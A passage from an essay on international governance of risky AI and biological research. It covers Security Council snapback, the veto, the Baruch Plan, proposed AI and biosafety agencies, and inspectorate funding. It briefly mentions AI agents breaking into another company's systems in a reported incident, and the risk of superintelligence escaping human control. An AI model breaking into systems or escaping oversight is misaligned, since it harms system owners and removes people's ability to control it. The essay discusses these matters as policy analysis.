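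1. A participant in the deal that thought another was breaking it could take the matter to a joint commission of the participants. The commission had 15 days to resolve it, unless they all agreed to take longer, and other stages could follow.
2. If the participant was still dissatisfied, it could notify the Security Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance".
3. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
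4. If the resolution passed, the sanctions stayed off.
5. If it failed, whether because of a veto or because it had fewer than nine votes, the old sanctions returned automatically at the end of the 30 days.

The important change is in the question that the Council votes on:

| | Ordinary procedure | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the Council | Should sanctions begin? | Should sanctions stay lifted? |
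| Effect of one veto | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Effect of fewer than nine votes in favour | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Who benefits from deadlock | The accused state | The state that made the accusation |

Any of the five permanent members can normally veto new sanctions, but snapback lets a single permanent member bring the old sanctions back.

### Iran's sanctions return, on paper

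France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August 2025 that Iran had exceeded the deal's nuclear limits and obstructed inspectors. On 19 September only four members, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, voted to keep the sanctions lifted. Nine voted against and two abstained, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months, and their proposal failed by the same margin. The 30 days ended on 27 September, and the sanctions returned without another vote.

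Snapback had worked as intended, but Russia's delegate told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025).

Russia and China argue that the three European governments had no right to use the clause and had not followed the proper procedure. They say resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and all the sanctions ended with it. Britain's delegate replied that a participant only had to notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance. The wording of the resolution favours the British reading. But the Europeans had begun the deal's own dispute procedure in January 2020 and then let the deadline slip, which gave their opponents an argument about procedure. China also blamed the crisis on the United States, which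 left the deal in 2018 while Iran was still largely complying with it.

The dispute has made the restored sanctions much harder to enforce. A committee of Council members is supposed to oversee them, but it decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In April 2026 Russia and China apparently blocked updates to its sanctions list and rejected the experts proposed for its panel, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). They could not stop the Council from discussing Iran, because the veto does not apply to procedural matters such as the agenda. In March they lost a vote on the agenda by 11 to 2, with two abstentions.

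The dispute over who should chair the Iran committee also delayed appointments to the Council's other committees. By July, the Council had gone longer without agreeing on chairs than at any time since it began recording the appointments in 1979 (Security Council Report, *July 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). The delay had lasted eight months by 19 August, when the elected members protested (Massoud, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, 2026).

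On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the Iran panel's mandate that eleven members had supported, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The vetoes ended the panel before it had received its new experts. In *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate*, Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member. The United States has accused Russia of sending Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, and wants to set up a separate multinational monitor, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

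Snapback therefore kept any state from vetoing the return of sanctions, but Russia and China could still obstruct nearly everything that followed. The sanctions may still impose costs because banks and shipping companies in many countries obey them, though the costs would be higher if Russia and China applied them too.

### Could a research treaty copy it?

A treaty on dangerous research could use a similar procedure, but the Council would have to approve a package of penalties in advance, to take effect if somebody broke the treaty. The Council had already imposed sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, so it could lift them and threaten to restore them. No such sanctions exist for a country that makes a mirror bacterium or secretly trains an AI system above an agreed limit. Approving penalties in advance would revive the dispute over whether the Council may legislate.

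The penalties could be narrower than those on Iran. For AI, they might stop exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. For biology, they might restrict synthetic DNA and specialised equipment, with exemptions for medical work. Narrow penalties would do less harm to ordinary people and might be easier for governments to accept in advance.

The trigger would need more safeguards. Under the Iran deal, a permanent member could make an accusation and then veto the resolution that would have kept sanctions off. If a research treaty copied this, the United States or China could bring penalties on the other because of a mistaken intelligence report. A fairer procedure would require the treaty's inspectors to report a breach, and perhaps two-thirds of its governing board to confirm it, before the 30 days began. The treaty would also have to define who could start the process. In 2020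 the United States tried to use the Iran clause two years after leaving the deal, and most Council members replied that it was no longer a participant.

Snapback is also slow compared with the research. The full procedure in the Iran deal would have taken about 65 days, which is enough time to finish some virus experiments or copy a trained model to another country. Automatic penalties might deter a government from starting the work, but they might come too late to interrupt it. Inspectors might need a separate power to order a temporary halt while the parties argue.

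The main difficulty is getting the permanent members to agree to such a clause. Russia and China accepted snapback in 2015, when it could apply only to Iran, but they lost the argument over its use and will probably be more cautious about accepting it again. The five might still agree to a clause that applied only to other countries, particularly for something that none of them wants, such as mirror bacteria. A clause that could also apply to them would require each to give up the protection of its veto in advance, and any of them could veto the resolution that created it.

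Even if all five permanent members accepted, automatic penalties against the largest economies would not be very credible. Most countries depend on trade with China or the United States, and many would suffer more from cutting that trade than from quietly ignoring the order. Barrett identified this weakness in agreements among many countries.

### Getting round the veto without amending the Charter

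If a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can take up the matter. In 1950 the Council was able to support South Korea against the North's invasion because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. After the Soviet delegate returned in August and began blocking further action, the Assembly adopted a resolution in November called Uniting for Peace. It allows the Assembly to meet in emergency session and recommend collective measures when disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from dealing with a threat to peace. Nine Council members can call such a session, and no permanent member can veto the call.

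In May 1951, after Chinese troops had entered the Korean War, the Assembly recommended that countries stop sending China arms, petroleum and other strategic goods. This is probably the closest precedent for an Assembly resolution against dangerous research. The Assembly could, for example, recommend that countries withhold advanced chips from a state that refused inspection. Only a few countries make those chips and the equipment for producing them, so the recommendation could matter even if most of the world ignored it. But the United States is one of those countries and has great influence over the others, so an embargo would be much more practical against China than against the United States.

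Later Assembly action has had mixed results. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed Council action over their attack on Egypt. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force, and the two countries withdrew, though American financial pressure was probably the main reason. In March 2022 the Assembly demanded, by 141 votes to 5, that Russia leave Ukraine, but Russia did not withdraw. An Assembly vote can help powerful countries organise pressure on a state, but those countries have to apply it themselves.

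Under a rule the General Assembly adopted in April 2022, its president must also call a debate within ten working days of any veto. The debate on the Iran panel took place on 1 October 2026, ten working days after the vetoes. Russia defended its vote, and the panel stayed closed. The embarrassment of a debate may occasionally discourage a veto over a minor matter, but a government that thinks its security is at stake can tolerate it.

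Since 2015, France and Mexico have asked the permanent members not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. A code of conduct from the same year contains a pledge for all Council members not to vote against credible action to stop genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Britain and France support the code, but China, Russia and the United States do not.

A similar pledge for research might cover only investigations. Permanent members could promise not to veto one that an independent group of scientists had requested. They would be giving up much less than if they accepted sanctions, and the pledge would have been useful if Russia's complaint in 2022 had been serious. But they could break it at any time, and governments that were hiding dangerous research would be the least likely to make it.

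### Amending the Charter

A permanent change to the veto would require an amendment under Article 108. Two-thirds of the UN's members (129 of 193) must adopt the amendment in the General Assembly, and two-thirds must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Any one of those five could therefore block an amendment to abolish the veto, even if every other country ratified it.

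Article 109 allows governments to hold a conference to review the whole Charter. Two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Council can call one, so no permanent member can prevent it. The conference can recommend changes by a two-thirds vote, but these need the same ratifications as any other amendment. In 1955 the Assembly decided in principle to hold a review conference at a suitable time, but it has never held one.

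The Article 109 Coalition wants the Assembly to call the conference now, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil raised the idea in 2024. Supporters hope that a conference would make it politically harder for the permanent members to refuse, because they would have to reject a complete plan in public. But governments could also use it to weaken parts of the Charter that still work. As long as the American government opposes even discussing new international controls on AI, a conference seems unlikely to persuade it to give up its veto over them.

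The Council's enlargement is a more encouraging precedent. In December 1963 the Assembly voted to increase the Council's membership from 11 to 15. Of the permanent members, only China, whose seat the government in Taiwan then held, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five ratified the change, which took effect in August 1965. Dozens of newly independent states had joined the UN, and the great powers wanted their goodwill.

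The change slightly reduced the permanent members' control. Before 1965 a resolution needed seven votes, so the six elected members could not pass one by themselves. A resolution now needs nine votes, which the ten elected members can supply if the permanent members abstain. But the amendment left the veto untouched, which made it much easier for the five to accept.

Most current proposals would enlarge the Council again. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan want permanent seats, which the present permanent members would have to approve, according to the *Security Council* entry in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. A larger Council would represent the world better, which might make countries more willing to obey its decisions, but it would not make those decisions easier to reach. Under one option from the reform talks, a Council of 27 could pass a resolution despite 12 negative votes,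 according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, but one veto would still block it.

Giving more states a veto would make deadlock more likely. If each permanent member independently had a 5% chance of vetoing a resolution, expanding from five permanent members to nine would raise the chance of at least one veto from about 23% to 37%. The four candidates have offered to postpone using a veto if they win permanent seats, which would delay this problem.

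The historian Michael Bess combines Council reform with new treaties in *Constructive Moves on the International Front for the Next 25 Years* (2022), a chapter of his book *Planet in Peril*. Bess thinks today's UN is too weak to deal with urgent dangers, so he would begin with ordinary diplomacy. He proposes a pact with inspections for biological weapons and synthetic biology, a treaty on AI and cyberwarfare, and another to restrain the arms race in the oceans and outer space. He also wants the United States to create an Office for Emerging Biotechnology and encourage other countries to set up their own, so that regulators could form a worldwide network.

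Alongside these measures, Bess would enlarge the Security Council, restrict the use of the veto and give the General Assembly new roles in peacebuilding. He calls these reforms moderate, which they are compared with the system of global governance he imagines for the twenty-second century. But a binding restriction on the veto would need the same five ratifications as abolishing it. Bess is right to put the treaties and national regulators first, since governments could start on them without waiting for the Charter to change. A treaty's members would still need some way to punish a violator, and if they relied on the Council, a permanent member could still veto the punishment.

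### The case for the veto

Defenders of the veto argue that the UN could not have included the great powers without it. The United States never joined the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and Germany, Italy and Japan left it in the 1930s. At the conference that wrote the Charter in 1945, Australia's foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, proposed limiting the veto. He lost by 20 votes to 10, because many delegations feared that the conference would collapse. More recently, the United States left WHO, where it had no veto, but has remained in the UN, which gives the defenders' argument some support.

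The veto may also prevent wars between major powers. If a majority of the Council could order military action against Russia or the United States, other countries would have to choose between ignoring the order and fighting a nuclear power. The permanent members have avoided a world war since 1945, though nuclear weapons and other causes may explain this better than the veto. American and Chinese troops did fight in Korea, before the government in Beijing held China's seat.

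These arguments are strong when the proposed response is force or severe sanctions against a nuclear-armed state. A war to shut down an AI laboratory could kill millions. Abolishing the veto would also do little to make such a state obey. The United States could refuse to close a data centre after losing a vote, just as it refused to comply with the International Court of Justice in 1986. The Council cannot coerce great powers partly because they are strong, and amending the Charter would not change that.

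This defence of the veto is much weaker when the proposed response is an investigation. Eight experts monitored sanctions on North Korea, and there was no realistic danger that their reports would start a world war. Yet permanent members can veto such work as easily as military action. For research that might cause a catastrophe by accident, early information may be more valuable than later punishment, because a government that learned of the danger might want to stop for its own sake.

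A research treaty could therefore keep fact-finding away from the Council. The IAEA's Board of Governors works without a veto, and on 9 September 2026 it voted to refer Iran to the Security Council. Russia's ambassador said the next day that his country would not let sanctions return "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Russia could obstruct the Council's response, but it had been unable to stop the board from finding against Iran. Other governments could use that finding to justify their own trade restrictions.

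## Proposals for new agencies, and the staff and money they need

The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a commission on the control of atomic energy. That June the American delegate to the commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an agency much more powerful than any the UN has had since.

### The Baruch Plan

Baruch worked from a report that a group of American advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had written that spring. They concluded that a simple ban on atomic weapons, checked by inspectors, would fail. The same plants could make fuel for power stations or explosive for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess at a government's intentions. The advisers also doubted that able scientists would want to spend their careers as inspectors.

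The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Governments could still carry out safer activities under licence, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. A national enrichment plant would be illegal whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would only have to find it. The main rule of the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, depends on the purpose of the work.

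The authority would also do the most advanced research, because its staff could not recognise a new route to the bomb if other scientists knew more than they did. Under Baruch's version, nobody else could study atomic explosives. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own territory.

Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member could use its veto to protect a violator. Every country would have given up ownership of part of a new industry. The United States would also have surrendered its atomic weapons, but only after the controls were working.

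Such ambitions were less unusual then than now. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) traces the idea of international control back to the physicist Niels Bohr, who appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt during the war. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a study of AI companies and international law, American lawyers discussed an international air force in detail in 1944, though enthusiasm for the idea faded within months.

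The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded to Baruch by proposing the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of which were American, and the veto would remain. At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's main points by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then needed the Security Council's support, but the Soviet Union could veto it there, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

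The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse. During the transition, the United States would have kept its bombs and the knowledge of how to build them, while foreigners inspected Soviet mines and factories. Most members of the new authority would probably have sided with the United States. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and historians disagree about whether he would have accepted any plan that stopped it.

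The order in which countries make concessions would matter just as much for AI. If the United States kept its best models until a new agency had inspected everyone else, China would have the same complaint the Soviet Union had in 1946. A simultaneous halt would be easier to accept, but the leading country would still give up more.

### What an AI agency might do

*Silicon Sovereigns* cites proposals for an international AI agency by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman in 2021 and by the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel in *The Economist* in April 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) grouped possible agencies by function: building expert agreement, setting standards, sharing access to the technology, and researching its safety.

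A body that assesses evidence requires the least from governments. The UN now has one, the Scientific Panel. Governments give up no powers to it, though they can no longer claim that nobody has warned them.

Setting standards requires somewhat more of governments, depending on whether the standards bind them. The usual model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets safety standards for air travel. Governments put its standards into national law, although they can notify ICAO where their own rules differ. ICAO audits the national authorities that supervise airlines, but does not inspect the airlines themselves.

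*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, built on this idea by proposing an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Its auditors would check whether each country's regulator enforced the agreed standards on companies there. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. A country would have to open its regulator to foreign auditors and accept limits on its trade, but its companies would not have to admit international inspectors.

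Aviation suggests this kind of pressure can work. In May 2021 American officials decided Mexico's aviation regulator did not meet ICAO standards, and barred Mexican airlines from adding new routes to the United States. Mexico strengthened its regulator and regained its rating in September 2023. But the United States could apply this pressure because Mexican airlines needed the American market. Few countries could give up American AI products if the United States failed an audit, or never asked for one. The scheme would also leave out military AI, and a lax regulator might satisfy the auditors on paper.

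An inspectorate would go further. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, with power to inspect systems and test whether they met safety standards. The following month, Secretary-General Guterres said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create it. Governments would have to let foreign inspectors into data centres and trust them with highly valuable commercial secrets.

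Guterres appointed 39 experts to advise him on the question. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended that governments start with lighter bodies rather than an agency, including a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, both of which now exist. The experts wrote that a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, might become necessary if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated.

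This was a sensible position in 2024, when governments had little shared evidence about frontier AI. It is harder to defend now, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in the Hugging Face incident and because a handful of companies make the most capable models. But political conditions have worsened, and the American government now opposes even discussions that might lead to an agency.

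Chinese institutions are more supportive of a central role for the UN. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a UN-centred system, arguing that national rules cannot contain AI's risks because data and models cross borders. A Chinese researcher and a British-based researcher led the paper, with contributors from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. No one has yet specified which data centres inspectors could enter, which makes a UN-centred system easier to support.

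*Silicon Sovereigns* raises another difficulty, which is that UN bodies often resist giving private companies a direct part in their work. The IAEA handles a similar problem through agreements that require states to give inspectors access to private as well as public plants. An AI agency could do the same, but it would need companies' engineers to explain what their systems were doing.

### Joint research, or a monopoly on it

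Governments could also do some of the research together. The usual comparison is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose members share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes an AI safety project of this type, which would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. Governments would mainly contribute money, while companies would have to share their models and might lose some of their best safety researchers to the project.

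This would be useful even if rivals kept racing, because a good method for controlling an AI system could help everyone. But it would not stop any company from building a dangerous one.

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be much closer to Baruch's authority. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and governments would ban such work everywhere else. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that in 2024 Emery-Xu and colleagues also revived the 1946 concept of international control.

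A monopoly would remove the pressure to race and make any outside project illegal, whatever its purpose. But governments would have to close the most advanced work at their own companies and trust a shared institution with the results. The consortium's host might be tempted to seize those results. The authority proposed in 1946 could have spread its plants around the world to reduce that risk, but distributing data centres would offer little protection because someone can copy a trained model in minutes.

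The consortium would also struggle to keep its discoveries secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, would not stop key ideas from leaking to rivals. Soviet spies did obtain bomb designs from Los Alamos. To keep its monopoly, the consortium would therefore need not only tight security but also inspectors to find outside projects and some way to stop them.

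### Treaties to halt the most dangerous development

Other proposals would postpone this research. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Bengio signed it. The statement did not specify who would enforce the ban.

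Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a detailed draft treaty the following month. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, including work on more efficient training methods. People could continue to use existing AI systems.

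The United States and China would lead this arrangement and lose the most from it, since they would have to halt an industry in which they have invested enormous sums. Smaller countries would lose the chance to catch up, and their universities would have to register modest collections of chips. Governments would also restrict what scientists may study, and inspectors would find compliance with those restrictions the hardest to check.

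The draft sets low limits because better algorithms would soon make higher ones less effective. Whether the restrictions are worth accepting depends mainly on how likely superintelligence is to escape human control.

No government has adopted the draft. Even the 22 countries that called for a new international institution in September 2026 did not commit to a halt.

### Is the IAEA a good model?

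Governments created the IAEA mainly to spread the peaceful use of nuclear technology, although advocates of an AI watchdog usually have its inspectors in mind. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency to the General Assembly in December 1953, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. Under his plan, governments would contribute nuclear material to a common store, and the agency would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. The statute that took effect in 1957 required the IAEA both to promote peaceful uses and to make sure that its help did not serve any military purpose.

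The IAEA still both spreads nuclear technology and guards against its misuse. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million to verification, or 39% of the 2026 operating budget. Another €127.3 million goes to nuclear power and science, the use of nuclear techniques in development, and the management of technical cooperation. The agency also expects €129.1 million for technical cooperation projects, which it funds separately. It therefore plans to spend more on spreading nuclear technology than on guarding against its misuse, although much of the work of spreading it, such as helping countries treat cancer, has little to do with weapons.

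Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly because they would receive technology in return. Many of them would have had little reason to join a body that only policed them. An AI agency could make a similar offer, perhaps of computing time or access to useful models, to the countries that complained to the Security Council about having no say in global rules.

But sharing can also spread the danger. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI agency that handed out the weights of a powerful model would face a similar problem, and could not take them back. It could reduce the risk by running the model itself and letting members use it remotely, as a supplier can provide medical isotopes without the reactor.

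The IAEA's inspection powers also grew slowly. It carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a small research reactor in Norway. In its early years it checked only the plants and materials that governments had placed under its control. Broader agreements covering all of a country's declared nuclear material followed in the 1970s, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. The agency gained its stronger protocol in 1997, 40 years after it was founded, and only because inspectors had discovered Iraq's secret programme.

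One argument for founding a weak AI agency now and strengthening it later is that it would already have trained staff and established procedures when a crisis made governments willing to act. The chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, instead had the right to conduct challenge inspections from its first day in 1997, but negotiators had spent more than a decade on its treaty. Either approach looks too slow for AI, whose leading models change several times a year.

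The most important difference is which countries escape inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five countries with a Security Council veto keep nuclear weapons. They accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. This arrangement helps prevent the spread of weapons to other countries, but it leaves the largest arsenals uninspected. An AI agency with the same exemption would inspect most countries but not the United States or China.

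Even strong legal powers do not guarantee access, as Iran has shown. IAEA (2026) estimated that its inspectors could no longer check 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium there. The inspectors had recently returned to the Bushehr power station, but not to the bombed sites.

The IAEA is a reasonable model for some parts of an AI agency, such as its technical staff, a board on which no country has a veto, and rules for protecting commercial secrets, but it is a poor model for restraining the countries furthest ahead in AI.

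### New bodies for biology

Kazakhstan made the best-known recent proposal for a new agency in biology. In September 2020 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev proposed to the General Assembly an International Agency for Biological Safety, which would be based on the BWC and answer to the Security Council. Kazakhstan has some experience of the subject, because the Soviet Union built a huge anthrax factory there, at Stepnogorsk.

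Tokayev did not specify whether the agency could enter laboratories, so it is hard to say how much governments would give up. They would lose very little if it mainly shared information and trained staff, but inspections would bring the same loss of secrecy that made the United States reject the BWC protocol in 2001. Making the agency answer to the Security Council would give each permanent member a way to obstruct it. A board of the treaty's members, like the IAEA's, would avoid this.

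The 2001 protocol would have created such a body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons, with a conference of all the parties, an executive council and a permanent technical staff, much like the OPCW. Governments could revive this plan without all the inspections. A permanent staff could compare countries' annual declarations, ask about gaps and follow scientific developments. Governments would have to answer the staff's questions but would not have to let anyone into a laboratory.

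Donaldson suggests a more modest addition in a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a group of former officials and security experts. She would create a unit to collect current information on emerging technologies and work out how to use them against biological threats. She thinks it could sit inside the BWC's support unit if governments greatly increased that body's funding. The new unit would help countries notice a danger sooner, but it could not order a laboratory to stop.

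The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism in the Secretary-General's office to investigate outbreaks whose cause is unknown. WHO can study a natural outbreak, and the Secretary-General can send experts when a government alleges a biological attack, but neither arrangement suits a disease that might have come from an animal, an accident or a weapon. The mechanism would have a permanent staff who could start work before anyone accused a government of wrongdoing.

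COVID-19 shows why investigating quickly would help. An international team organised by WHO did not begin work in Wuhan, China, until January 2021, more than a year after the first known cases. In June 2025 WHO's advisers on the origins of new pathogens reported that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source, but they could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not provided hundreds of early genetic sequences that WHO had requested, or enough information about work and safety in Wuhan's laboratories.

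A permanent team would have had its experts and equipment ready in early 2020, but China could still have kept it out. Governments would have to give up a great deal to let the mechanism investigate without their consent. A version that needed their consent would require them to give up little, and it would still have some value, because a refusal would be easier to notice if every country had agreed in advance what a normal investigation involved. The mechanism would discourage careless research only indirectly, by making it more likely that a government would have to answer for an accident.

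### Staff and money

Governments spend very different amounts on checking nuclear, chemical and biological agreements. The OPCW had about €70 million a year in 2019, according to Rhodes and Kemp, and its 2026 budget was set at €82.9 million (OPCW 2025). Toby Ord put the BWC's annual budget at $1.4 million in 2020 and wrote that an average McDonald's restaurant had more, a comparison Donaldson also makes.

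The UN's disarmament office and its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies are also small. The latter dates from January 2025 and coordinates much of the UN's work on AI.

| Body | Money | Staff | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC support unit | About $1.4 million for the whole convention in 2020 | 4 | None |
| OPCW | €82.9 million in 2026, including €33.2 million for verification | About 500 in 2019 | 210 industry inspections planned for 2026 |
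| IAEA safeguards | €171.4 million in 2026 | About 800 | More than 3,000 field activities in 2024 |
| UN disarmament office | Roughly $15 million a year from the regular budget before the 2026 cuts, plus donations | Several dozen | No routine inspections |
| UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | A small share of the UN's regular budget, plus donations | A small secretariat | None |
| OpenAI, for comparison | $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025 | Thousands | Mostly tests of its own systems |

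The IAEA staff figure comes from The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), which describes all 800 as inspectors, though the figure probably includes analysts and other specialists. The technology publication The Information reported the OpenAI figure, and AI companies' spending has grown quickly since then.

At that rate, OpenAI spent about $37 million a day on research and development, enough to match the IAEA's annual budget for nuclear verification in about five days and the OPCW's entire annual budget in less than three.

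The comparison exaggerates the problem in one respect, because an inspectorate does not need to spend as much as the industry it inspects. The IAEA, for example, has far less money than the nuclear industry. But AI inspectors would have to compete with the companies for the same engineers, and some methods of inspection need expensive computing. If a training run cost $1 billion and inspectors repeated 3% of it to check the developer's records, the computing alone would cost $30 million, about four-fifths of the OPCW's verification budget for 2026. The developer could supply the computing, but the inspectors would then need to be sure that nobody had tampered with it.

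The existing budgets also give a rough idea of what biological inspections would cost. The IAEA's verification budget is about €57,000 per field activity. The OPCW's is about €158,000 per planned industry inspection, which overstates the cost because the money also pays for other work. At these rates, 50 well-chosen visits a year would cost between €3 million and €8 million. Visiting 1,000 laboratories as often as UNSCOM visited its Iraqi sites would cost between €217 million and €600 million.

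### When the largest payer withholds its dues

UN members do not always pay their share of an agreed budget. The UN finished 2025 with a record $1.56 billion in unpaid dues to its regular budget, more than double the figure a year earlier (Massoud, 2026, *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'*). It had collected less than 77% of what members owed. In January 2026 Guterres warned that the organisation could run out of money by July. It cannot borrow from banks, and an official said it might have to close its New York headquarters and cancel September's meeting of world leaders.

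The United States owed about 95% of the debt. It paid the UN nothing in 2025 and $160 million in February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026). In September it paid $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping. It still owed $1.312 billion to the regular budget, according to Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute*, and roughly $4.2 billion in all.

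The September payment also protected America's vote in the General Assembly. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a country can lose its vote there when it owes at least two years' dues. Venezuela has lost its vote this way. The rule gives governments a reason to pay something eventually, but a country can stay almost two years behind without penalty. Article 19 also does not affect voting in the Security Council.

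The UN has responded mainly by cutting its budget and staff. Its regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, about 7% less than in 2025, and IISD reported that the UN would abolish 2,900 posts. According to Global Issues' *'Need for UN has never been greater,' UN chief says* (2026), the number of posts cut had reached 3,116 by October, and Guterres proposed reducing spending by another 1.2% in 2027.

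American critics have a reasonable case for some of these cuts. Navarro (2026) accepts in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* that the UN has duplicated programmes and too much bureaucracy, but argues that nobody can judge an organisation's efficiency when its spending depends on whether members have paid. In autumn 2025 the UN had to borrow $250 million from its reserve to pay staff for September, and then took more from other internal accounts.

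An accounting rule made the shortage worse. When the UN spent less than planned, it had to credit the difference to its members, even if it had underspent because they had not paid. The General Assembly suspended the rule in June 2026 for a four-year trial, so the UN will return unspent money only if it has the cash. Without the change, it would have given up $420 million in January 2027. The UN's controller told Xinhua that the decision would keep the UN running but had not fixed its finances.

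A new inspectorate could have its own budget outside the UN, as the IAEA and OPCW do, but it would probably depend on the same governments for money. The United States and China provide 45% of the IAEA's budget, and The Korea Times reports that both have increasingly paid late. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* put the IAEA's unpaid dues for 2025 at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the total. In June 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency could not meet its legal obligations unless it soon received significant payments.

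The IAEA's members also held its budget for 2026 and 2027 at the 2025 level, although the agency had asked only for an increase to cover inflation. This cut €51 million from its proposed budget over the two years, while the amount of nuclear material it has to check reached a record.

The chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, is in even more trouble. In November 2026 its new director general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that it was missing a quarter of its annual budget, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). It had already used up its €8 million reserve. It planned to pause operational activities in December and might have to suspend its work on destroying chemical weapons in Syria, where inspectors have found large undeclared stocks since the fall of Bashar al-Assad. One outside expert cited in The Times of Israel's *Missing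 US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* said the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million share by October. If so, unpaid American contributions accounted for about two-thirds of the gap.

The unpaid American dues, about €14 million, are trivial for the United States and for any large AI company, but the shortfall can stop international inspections. By withholding dues, a large contributor can therefore exercise something like an informal veto without a vote or a public explanation. An agency that inspected American AI companies would be especially vulnerable to this.

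Governments could make a new agency less vulnerable by capping each country's share of the budget, or by requiring members to pay a year in advance and build up a reserve large enough to cover a long dispute. They could also charge the industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention already makes states that possess chemical weapons reimburse some of the cost of checking that the weapons are destroyed, although the OPCW expects only about €248,000 from this in 2026.

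A fee of 1% on OpenAI's research spending in 2025 would have raised about $134 million, more than the OPCW's whole budget. The agency would need safeguards against becoming dependent on the companies it inspected. Governments would have to collect the fee, and if the US Congress refused to authorise it, the agency would lack its largest source of income.

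## Agreements outside the UN, and objections to one global authority

The governments that could veto or underfund a UN inspectorate are mostly the ones whose research it would have to inspect. One objection to a UN authority is therefore that these governments could negotiate limits directly if they wanted them, without waiting for the UN's other members, and that a UN vote would be unlikely to change their minds if they didn't.

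The argument is much stronger for frontier AI, which two countries dominate, than for biology. Cold War treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a precedent.

### What the United States and the Soviet Union agreed

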